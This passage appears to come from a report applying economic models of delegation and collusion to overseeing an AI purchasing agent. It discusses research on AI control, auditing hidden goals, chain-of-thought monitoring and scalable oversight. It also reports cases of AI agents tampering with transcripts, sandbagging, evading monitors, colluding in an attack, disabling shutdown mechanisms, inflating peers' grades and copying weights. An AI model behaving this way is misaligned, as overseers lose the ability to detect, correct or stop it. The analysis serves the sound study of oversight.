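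The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence of how agents respond when they expect to be checked. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing their tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so according to METR the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Expecting a check led the agents to keep looking for ways to make the answers seem legitimate, but it also led many of them to work on concealment. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents clearly showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

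The deterrence formula treats p as fixed, but these agents tried to lower it. In the printer-paper example with L = 1, diverting an order loses the controller about 0.02 deliveries on average when p is 0.10. If the controller could reduce p to 0.05 by hiding the cheaper quote, diverting the order would instead gain it about 0.04 deliveries, and it would benefit overall unless hiding the quote lost it more than that. The manager should therefore make records hard to falsify before she raises the penalty.

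A threat also has little effect on an agent that has nothing left to lose. Some agents believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, because their transcripts already showed the forbidden answer. Other agents asked them to run experiments that would probably end the volunteers' runs but might help the group, and some agreed. A controller that expected the manager to replace it on Friday might be similarly hard to deter. The comparison is limited because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, and the model behind most of the activity was unusually persistent.

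### Test tasks

The manager can also give the controller orders for which she already knows the right answer. She might plant two quotes like those for paper and see which one it approves. In an afternoon, such tests can reveal a preference for speed, and she can vary one detail at a time. But a controller that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

Suppose an overseer announces that she will check 100 of the controller's purchase orders and secretly checks another 100 of the same kind. If the controller overpays on two of the announced orders and ten of the unannounced ones, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about one time in 30. This would suggest that the controller behaves differently when it expects a check, as long as it couldn't tell that she was checking the second group too.

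Even this may not be enough for the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that the model does so on its own, but a manager who sees a poor result can't assume that the controller was doing its best.

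### Alignment audits and internal states

In an alignment audit, an investigator questions and tests a model to find an undisclosed goal or habit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on 56 models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if at least one was right.

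With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by using another model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs when they had trained the model on documents describing the behaviour. When they had instead trained it on examples of the behaviour and then used the stronger method to prevent confessions, the tool lost most of its advantage.

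A preference for fast suppliers would probably be among the easier behaviours to find, because it affects ordinary orders. In *AuditBench*, the investigator reliably found behaviours such as flattery that appeared in normal conversation. A preference that appears only when one supplier makes an offer would be harder to find.

A clean audit at these rates is only mildly reassuring. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the controller has a hidden goal, and an audit would find that goal 58 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers her estimate to about 4.5 per cent. With ordinary chat, it would fall only to about 6.7 per cent. These figures may be too optimistic, because the investigator in *AuditBench* knew that each model had something to hide and could guess ten times. However, the investigator was a small model, and a stronger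 one might do better.

Examining a model's internal states avoids relying on what it writes, but in *AuditBench* the tools for doing so performed worse than the best tools that used only text. One tool that tries to break a model's calculations into recognisable concepts, and another that tries to read its half-finished predictions, helped very little. Success fell to 22.3 per cent with a third tool, which tries to push the model's internal state towards honesty. The most useful tools helped on some behaviours, but mainly in models that were already easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also observed that the investigator sometimes ignored evidence from a good tool or couldn't separate it from noise.

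The wholesaler could run the chat tests itself, but it can't examine the internal states of a model that it uses through a developer's service. For those, it would have to rely on the developer's results, which may come from testing the general model without the wholesaler's instructions, the on-time score or the months of accumulated summaries.

### Reading the controller's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the controller writes "the slower supplier is cheaper overall but would lower my score", that gives the manager better evidence of its goal than any invoice could. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A controller could evade this monitoring by changing what it writes, but an earlier generation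 of models seemed unable to do so. OpenAI found that they struggled to control their written reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring it.

GPT-6 Astra has weakened that reassurance. OpenAI says the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers asked it to carry out some kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. It was also more likely than earlier models to change its written reasoning when it had information that someone was grading it, according to Gizmodo's account of the model's safety documentation.

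OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it was told to, and the company has seen no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The drop in flags is hard to interpret if the model has also become harder to monitor. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of its successor's, the successor receives half as many flags even when both misbehave equally often. OpenAI reports other evaluations in which Astra stays within its limits better, so the improvement may well be real. But for this kind of model, a manager should treat clean reasoning as weaker evidence than she would have a year earlier. OpenAI concludes that developers need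 auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### The "Invisible Orchestrators" experiment

A controller's work may look fine even when something is wrong inside the controller. The psychiatrist Fukui (2026) claims to have found such a case in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*. Fukui ran 365 group sessions with five agents each, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a visible leader that summarised the discussion under its own name. Others had a hidden orchestrator that edited and redistributed messages, while the workers saw only notices that team policy had changed. In the rest, all agents were equals.

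In 180 sessions, the agents discussed life in a shared home where an automated system made increasingly coercive demands. They could speak publicly, write private monologues or whisper to particular agents. Fukui summarised their behaviour in a "dissociation index":

DI = z(share of private monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Each z is the number of standard deviations from the average. Among groups that had received lengthy ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.653 with a hidden orchestrator and −0.341 with a visible leader. The standardised difference was 0.975 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). About 44 per cent of hidden orchestrators' actions were private monologue, compared with 11 per cent of their workers' actions.

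In the other 185 sessions, groups with the same structures reviewed a software specification. Fukui planted three errors in 125 of the copies, and every group that received one of those copies found at least one error. The structure made no detectable difference. Fukui concludes that tests based only on output would miss the distortion.

The index is weak evidence for that conclusion. It counts keywords, and Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked whether the words correspond to the supposed states. Groups with hidden orchestrators used slightly fewer protective words than those with visible leaders, which lowers the index, and the overall increase grew when Fukui removed the sexual words. The increase must therefore come mainly from private monologue. But the hidden orchestrator's instructions say that members can't directly see its statements, which gives it a good reason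 to speak less and write more privately. If all agents acted equally often, the orchestrator alone would account for about half of the increase in the group's share of monologue. The workers' increase needs another explanation, since they didn't receive that instruction.

The unchanged code reviews are also weak evidence. Every group succeeded at the task, so it couldn't reveal differences between them, and the scoring was lenient enough that all 60 reviews of error-free copies also produced keyword hits. The index and the review results come from different tasks, so Fukui never showed a group with distorted reasoning doing flawless work on the same problem.

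All the main results come from one model. Fukui tried Llama 3.3 in small pilots, but its success at finding errors fell from 89 to 11 per cent across three rounds, and he left it out of the main study. He registered the study on 15 March 2026, after collecting the discussion data but, by his account, before analysing any of it. He had not predicted the large gap between orchestrators and workers, and found it only afterwards.

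None of the orchestrators had a goal that differed from its principal's, so even a sound version of the experiment would not test for divergence. Fukui suggests the share of private monologue as a warning sign in real systems. On this evidence, the manager would do better to spend her time on random audits.

### When the real structure differs from the intended one

All the methods so far assume that the manager knows which agent is the controller. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had not designed a hierarchy with a controller, and it had intended to keep the agents in its tests isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days through a shared internal service meant for another purpose, and about 700 took part in the attack.

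Some agents appointed themselves coordinators. One sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those sent while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent, but the coordinator's influence clearly extended well beyond its own messages. The intended structure was 1,200 separate agents, so anyone who examined only that structure would have missed the coordinator.

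The wholesaler's system has 21 agents, which form 210 possible pairs. Only 20 of these pairs are official links between the controller and a local agent. A log of those links would not include messages within the other 190 pairs or notes left in shared files. If five agents switched to the same supplier on the same day and the log contained no instruction from the controller, the manager should look for another channel. Otherwise, she might blame and replace a controller that had nothing to do with the decision.

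According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the discussion. This suggests that the wholesaler should do extra checks on orders with targets that nobody can meet, such as next-day delivery during a port closure, on top of the random sample.

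OpenAI had some of the evidence well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the improvised communication, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company's response leaders did not understand the messages between agents, and testing resumed on 7 July after a short pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

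OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. OpenAI also now expects staff who receive an urgent alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The manager could similarly decide before an audit how many diverted orders would make her stop the controller.

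Somebody still has to read the evidence, and many of METR's transcripts were so long that the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

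## Adding a second overseer, and the risk of collusion

The manager doesn't have time to read the evidence herself, so she might give the job to another AI agent. This overseer would check the controller's orders and report directly to her. But she needs a reason to trust the overseer. If she rechecks all its work, she is back to spending 50 hours a week on it. If she adds another agent to check the overseer, she needs a reason to trust that one too.

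### Who monitors the monitor

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, gives a well-known answer to the question of who monitors the monitor. When two people lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the result how hard each of them lifted, so both have a reason to slack. A specialist who watches them can reduce the slacking but may slack as well. Alchian and Demsetz's solution is to make the monitor a residual claimant, who keeps whatever remains after the team members receive their agreed pay. Any slacking that the monitor fails to prevent then reduces the monitor's own income, so nobody else has to watch the monitor.

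At the wholesaler, the overseer would keep the money it saved, up to the whole weekly loss of $25,500. The manager would benefit only if the overseer had paid her a fixed fee for the position, say $20,000 a week. An AI agent can't pay a fee, and the savings, like any payment to the controller, would matter to it only as a score in its training or instructions. Gabison and Xian point out that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives has to understand what "motivates" it, or assume that it responds to the incentives that work on people. The wholesaler can't easily find out what motivates a model it rents, and it would be guessing if it assumed that the model responds as people do.

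The overseer's score could also be flawed in the same way as the controller's. An overseer scored on getting lower prices would object to fast suppliers even when a late delivery would be very expensive.

Even if the overseer can't own money, its supplier can, so the wholesaler could pay the supplier a share of every overpayment that the overseer finds and the manager confirms. This would give the supplier a reason to build an attentive overseer. It works less well if the same company also supplies the controller, because every finding would then count against its own product.

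### Tirole's model of collusion

An overseer may also do better by siding with the agent it oversees. Tirole analysed this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published 1986) using three parties. An agent does the work, a supervisor gathers information about it, and a principal decides what the other two receive. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the principal, who must pay before she can observe the true quality.

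If secret deals are impossible, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed salary, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. Apart from the cost of the salary, the principal does as well as if she had inspected the sample herself.

But a worker who loses pay for faulty parts has a reason to offer the engineer something for a better report, and an engineer on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting. The principal can't fix this by paying the engineer less when there are many faults and hoping the engineer will pass the penalty on to the worker, because the two do best by sending whichever report brings in the most money and sharing it. In this example the reports become worthless, and the principal would not hire the engineer. Tirole calls the secret benefits "hidden transfers" and expects most of them to take forms other than money.

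The result is this extreme because the principal observes only that the parts arrived. If she also observes something related to their quality, she can make the engineer's pay depend on it, which gives the engineer a reason to push the worker. The wholesaler's manager has such information in the warehouse's delivery records and in the quotes her clerk collects from suppliers that the controller never contacts.

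Tirole also shows that the principal loses if the supervisor and the agent can agree on their own terms after she has set hers. This gives the manager a reason to write the overseer's instructions herself and to make sure the controller can't add to them.

As evidence that such coalitions exist, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information about the workshops from their foremen, who usually sided with the employees. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor is an exception in Tirole's model because the monitor keeps the profit. A supervisor can take all the profit and pay the principal a fixed amount if the outcome is a sum of money and the supervisor doesn't mind risk. A bribe to overlook bad work is then pointless, because the supervisor bears the cost of that work.

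### The price of an honest report

The principal can also outbid the bribe. Suppose that concealing a fault is worth 10 to the agent, so the agent will give up to 10 for the supervisor's silence. Favours usually lose some of their value on the way, and here 80 per cent survives, so the supervisor receives at most 8. If the principal pays 6 for reporting the fault, the agent can offer 7 and both of them gain from a deal. If she pays at least 8, the agent can't offer more. In general, when concealment is worth D and a share k of a side payment survives, the reward w for reporting has to satisfy

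w ≥ kD

The principal can therefore secure honesty with a smaller reward if she makes favours harder to deliver. If only 30 per cent of a favour's value reached its recipient, a reward of 3 would be enough.

The fixed loss in side payments comes from the 1992 version of Tirole's model. According to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), the trade-off in the 1986 version is between the incentive to resist a coalition and the supervisor's wish for a steady income. If one check in 20 finds a fault, a reward of 8 adds an average of 0.40 per check to the supervisor's pay. A supervisor who cares only about average pay would accept a salary cut of 0.40 per check, so honesty would cost the principal nothing extra. One who dislikes uncertain pay would accept only a smaller cut. Nobody knows whether an AI overseer would have a comparable dislike of uncertain rewards.

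Rewarding the overseer for reporting faults also gives it a reason to invent them. The manager should therefore credit it only for reports with evidence she can check quickly, such as the rejected quote for paper.

The two parties can also make their deal before the check takes place. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent that pays the supervisor not to monitor, which leaves the supervisor with nothing to misreport. The paper concludes that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. At the wholesaler, a log of the files the overseer opens would reveal the crudest version, in which the overseer passes 1,000 orders without opening any quotes.

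### What could replace a bribe between AI agents

AI agents can trade leniency instead of money. Suppose the controller and the overseer sometimes check each other's work. The overseer gains 3 by reporting a fault today, but if it stays silent, the controller will return the favour next week, which is worth 8. If the two will certainly meet again, silence is worth more. If the manager picks the overseer at random from ten candidates each week, the favour is worth only 0.8 on average, so reporting is worth more. Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions in this way, and uses this to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Rotation is easy with software, since the manager can start the overseer with a fresh context every week. The overseer then can't remember a favour unless a shared file records it.

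An overseer that shares the controller's goals has a reason to collude even if the controller offers it nothing. If the wholesaler scores the overseer on punctuality too, the overseer benefits whenever the controller picks a fast supplier. If that benefit is worth 4 per order, the manager would have to reward the overseer with more than 4 to report an overpayment, and with at least 12 if the controller could add a favour worth 8. The manager should therefore keep the controller's score out of the overseer's instructions.

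Shared training can have the same effect without any deal or common interest if it gives both agents the same blind spots. Anthropic explained the lenient manager in Project Vend this way. Rewarding an overseer for reporting faults doesn't help with shared blind spots, because it can't report a fault it doesn't notice.

### Why independence matters

Suppose each of two overseers misses 10 per cent of faults. Both will miss a given fault 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and more often if they tend to miss the same faults.

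Let X be 1 if the first overseer misses a fault and 0 if it catches it, and let Y be the same for the second. XY is 1 only when both miss, so the probability that both miss is the average of XY. By the definition of covariance,

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Each average is p, the chance of a miss. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p). The covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, which here gives rp(1 − p). So

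P(both miss) = p² + rp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Chance that the second misses a fault the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the controller overpays on 100 orders in a week, a single overseer misses about ten of them. Adding a second overseer would cut this to about one if the two overseers' misses were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they would both miss five or six.

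Adding more overseers of the same kind may hardly help. A correlation of 0.5 between two copies' misses would arise, for example, if 5.3 per cent of faults were invisible to every copy of a model and each copy missed a random 5 per cent of the rest. A third copy would then reduce the share of faults that every copy misses from 5.5 to 5.3 per cent, and further copies would barely reduce it. The manager would do slightly better with an independent second overseer that misses half of all faults, because only 5 per cent of faults would then get past both overseers. So a different model with different sources of information may be more useful as a second overseer than a more accurate model.

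She can estimate the correlation by planting 100 overpriced orders and comparing which ones the two overseers miss. If each misses ten and their errors are independent, they should have about one miss in common. Five or more shared misses would happen by chance less than one time in 200. This test can't distinguish collusion from a shared blind spot. Some correlation is likely even between unrelated models, because some faults are hard for any overseer to see.

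A second overseer also raises more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 900 good orders and the errors are independent, the manager has about 36 false alarms to check instead of 18. At three minutes each, checking them takes her about an hour and 47 minutes, up from 54 minutes.

### Nested oversight

A weaker overseer may be unable to supervise a capable controller, but an equally capable overseer may be no easier to trust than the controller. One proposed solution is nested oversight, in which a model that people already trust oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model is then trusted to oversee the next, and so on.

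Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treated each step as a game between an overseer, the "Guard", and a model that tries to evade it, the "Houdini". Models played against one another in both roles, and each received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in points into a chance of winning:

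P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard whose rating equals the Houdini's wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps.

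They used four games. The table gives their estimates of how often nested oversight would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | How the Houdini wins | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | It persuades a judge to choose its side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | It survives the votes of five players who are looking for it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | It hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
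| Wargames | It escapes from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is only slightly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking a side at random, although it is much higher than the figures for the others.

Every step has to succeed, so the chain's success rate is the product of its steps' success rates. Splitting a large gap into smaller ones makes each step easier but adds steps that can fail. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and the target is 400 points more able than the first Guard. With one step, the two are evenly matched and oversight succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and the chain 58 per cent. With four steps, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time but the chain only 52 per cent. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, one step would succeed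 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent. Engels and colleagues found more generally that intermediate overseers help when the game favours the Guard, and that otherwise a single step is best.

They also found that greater ability didn't always favour the evader. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models became better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more than the Guards, but only because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, not because those backdoors were harder to spot.

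Even if oversight usually works, each new replacement makes it more likely to have failed at least once. If the wholesaler moved to a stronger controller every quarter and oversight failed one time in ten, the chance of no failures would fall below half at the seventh replacement (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

These games resemble a working hierarchy only loosely. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated the results for chains from the fitted lines, and they warn that errors in real oversight may carry over from one step to the next. They also instructed the Houdinis to deceive. At the wholesaler, an overseer can miss most overpriced orders and still catch enough to alert the manager. If it recognises only 10 per cent of them, it finds about ten of the 100 each week. But a standing rule such as the 95 per cent punctuality requirement may not look wrong in any single order.

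In all four games, Engels and colleagues gave the Guard the goal of stopping the Houdini. They mention that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, but they didn't study this. So their estimates don't cover an overseer that would rather protect the agent it is checking.

### Experiments on models that shield other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested for this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026). They gave a model a routine job at a fictional AI company, such as grading another agent's work or moving files off a server that was about to close. If the model did the job properly, the company would shut the other agent down. In one task, the model had to score 20 answers that the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark. Nobody asked the model to protect the other agent, and it learned only how well the two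 had worked together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They raised its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server, or followed the rules only when they believed someone was watching. They did this even for agents with a poor record of cooperation, though more often for those with a good one. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the most extreme results, which are not typical: Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly agent in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied weights in up to 97 per cent.

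Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. The manager would much prefer this to a falsified grade, because she would at least know that she had no report.

Yang ran a similar experiment on four models in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*. Some overrode the decision, some refused on principle, and some complied fully. Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when another agent was present. The rate rose from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. If this happens outside the laboratory, adding an overseer could change how the controller behaves.

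Critics have questioned what such results mean. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports objections that the set-up may have produced the behaviour and that the models may have recognised they were in a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai found the results unsurprising, since the models learn from text written by people, who tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute preferred to say that "models are just doing weird things". Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without claiming a motive.

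This reply answers the complaint about the name, and the manager receives a false grade whatever the motive. But it doesn't answer the objection about simulations. If a model protects its peer because the scene resembles a story about AI, it may behave differently when it checks invoices. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped scheming to save themselves once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, says her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the file-copying task in two tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights, although the scenario was still invented.

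*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) independently repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. It confirmed that models favour agents they have worked well with, but not how strongly. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7 per cent figure, differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had altered the service. A company that tests its overseer only once may therefore be relying on an outdated result.

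The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the employee about as much as an AI agent, which counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to other AI systems. A general reluctance to cause harm would explain the results at least as well, and would make these models similar to Crozier's foremen.

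In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect their peers more often, although the trend was uneven. A manager who saves money by running the overseer on a small model may therefore get a more lenient one. In 99 per cent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its written reasoning contained an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification, so the overseer's reasoning is worth monitoring, at least for that model. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, classified the reasoning and also scored some of the misconduct. The researchers checked 50 of its scores by hand.

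All this evidence comes from staged tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents helped one another without permission during the attack on Hugging Face, but none of them was assigned to oversee the others.

The shielding in these experiments isn't strictly a deal of the kind Tirole describes, because the other agent offered nothing in return. It isn't clear that a reward for honest reports would have stopped it. The manager could instead avoid telling the overseer about its history with the controller and the consequences of a low grade, which seem to prompt the leniency. She could also ask the overseer only for the price paid and the lowest quote on each order, and let a simple program decide whether the controller passes. None of the experiments above tested these precautions, but the last one is consistent with Tirole's prediction that organisations facing coalitions will rely on impersonal rules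 and leave their supervisors less discretion.

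## How much authority to give a controller that may be biased

The manager may never learn whether her controller shares her goals, so she has to decide how much authority to give it while she is unsure. A simple economic model of this decision gives an exact answer if she knows how far the controller's goals differ from hers, and it helps show what goes wrong if she doesn't.

### The delegation model

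Suppose the right amount to spend on faster delivery varies each week between nothing and $50,000, depending on how empty the shelves are. Only the controller knows this week's figure. Let θ be that figure as a share of $50,000, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The manager wants y, the share actually spent, to equal θ. Her loss is (y − θ)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The controller prefers to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. If b = 0.2, it prefers to spend $10,000 more each week than she does.

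If she ignores the controller, her best choice is the average need, y = 0.5. Her expected loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the controller decide, it always spends θ + b, so she loses b² = 0.040. Bengt Holmström studied when a principal should delegate like this, and within what limits, in work published in 1977 and 1984.

She could also ask the controller how much is needed and then decide herself. But if she believed its report, it would ask for 0.2 too much, and if she subtracted 0.2, it would ask for 0.4 too much. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such an agent can credibly give only a rough report. At b = 0.2, the controller can say no more than "a little" or "a lot". Let a be the need at which it switches from one to the other. The manager responds to each report with the average need it implies,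 a/2 or (1 + a)/2. At the switching point the controller must be indifferent, so its preferred amount lies halfway between her two responses:

a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b = 0.1

The controller therefore says "a lot" in nine weeks out of ten. Needs spread evenly over an interval of length d have a variance of d²/12, so her expected loss is (0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.9²)/12, or about 0.061. Once b reaches 0.25, no report is credible, so she gains nothing by asking.

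Her best option is to let the controller decide up to a ceiling c. While the need is below c − b, the controller overspends by b. Above that point it spends exactly c, which is too much at first and too little when the need exceeds c. Her expected loss is

L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8, or $40,000, and her loss falls to about 0.029.

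| What the manager does | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the controller | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Decides from its report | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Delegates fully | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Delegates with a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.075 |

The ceiling changes nothing in weeks that need less than $30,000, and the controller still overspends by $10,000. In weeks that need between $30,000 and $50,000, the ceiling holds spending at $40,000, which is what those weeks need on average, and the expected loss falls from 0.040 to 0.013. This works without an honest report from the controller, and she still benefits from the controller's knowledge in weeks that need less than $30,000. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that no more elaborate list of permitted amounts does better in this setting.

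*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found more generally that a principal should delegate rather than rely on reports unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty. It also found that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A manager who can cut any request gives the controller a reason to distort its requests, so she learns less from them. A ceiling avoids this only if she leaves the decisions below it alone.

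### When the bias is unknown

A ceiling of 0.8 is ideal only if b is 0.2. If b is actually 0.4, she loses 0.088, slightly more than she would lose by ignoring the controller. If b is zero, the ceiling is unnecessary, but she loses only 0.003 by imposing it.

If she thinks the two cases equally likely, the best ceiling is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², or about 0.72. This is lower than the 0.8 she would get from the average bias, because a large bias does disproportionate damage. The adjustment matters less than having a ceiling, since her expected loss falls from 0.080 with full delegation to 0.045 with a ceiling of 0.8 and 0.044 with a ceiling of 0.72.

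*Friend or Foe* (2025) examines a more extreme uncertainty, in which the designer doesn't know whether an AI agent wants to help or hurt. In this model, a misaligned agent avoids detection by telling only lies that fit the designer's data. The manager could therefore check requests against the warehouse's records. If similar weeks never needed more than $25,000, a request for $45,000 should make her suspicious.

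The bias can also change. An update to the underlying model might raise b from 0.2 to 0.4 overnight. With a ceiling of 0.8, spending would then reach the ceiling in 60 per cent of weeks instead of 40 per cent. This increase would be a useful warning, but a run of busy weeks would also produce it, and a controller that knew its overseer was counting these weeks could keep spending just below the ceiling.

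If she doesn't know whether the controller spends too much or too little, she can add a floor of 0.2. If the bias turns out to be upward, with b = 0.2, the floor has no effect, because the controller would never choose to spend less than that. A bias that runs in several directions at once is much harder to deal with. Suppose the controller spends $10,000 too much on speeding up paper and $10,000 too little on speeding up packaging. The total is right, so no ceiling on the total will reveal the problem. A controller could also stay under the ceiling by buying worse paper from a fast supplier.

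A biased controller may still be worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision only to an agent whose values almost perfectly match its own. But a capable agent may reach opportunities that a better-aligned one can't. If the controller overspends by $10,000 a week but saves $30,000 by comparing hundreds of suppliers, the manager does better with it than with a loyal clerk who has time to compare only five. The analysis assumes that both parties are consistent maximisers, which, according to the paper, is rarely true of neural networks.

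### Practical limits and their costs

A limit on each order does little to control spending without a limit on the total. If the wholesaler normally spends $2 million a week and allows $5,000 an order, 1,000 orders in a week could still cost $5 million. A weekly limit prevents that, but the controller might use it up by Thursday on fast deliveries and leave the manager to choose between approving more money and accepting empty shelves.

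Separate totals for the 20 product groups would protect each group's share, but they need more slack. Suppose each group's weekly need has a standard deviation of $10,000 and the groups vary independently. One standard deviation of slack on the overall total is √20 × $10,000, or about $44,700. One standard deviation of slack for every group is 20 × $10,000 = $200,000, and a biased controller could spend all of it.

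Companies already use limits of this kind. For example, agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Australia's industry department.

Some decisions should stay with people, and the manager gains most by reserving those that affect many orders. The 95 per cent punctuality rule, a single decision, cost about $25,500 a week. If the controller needed her consent to change a standing rule, add a supplier or sign a contract longer than three months, she might receive five requests a week. At 15 minutes each, they would take an hour and a quarter, a small fraction of the time needed to approve individual orders.

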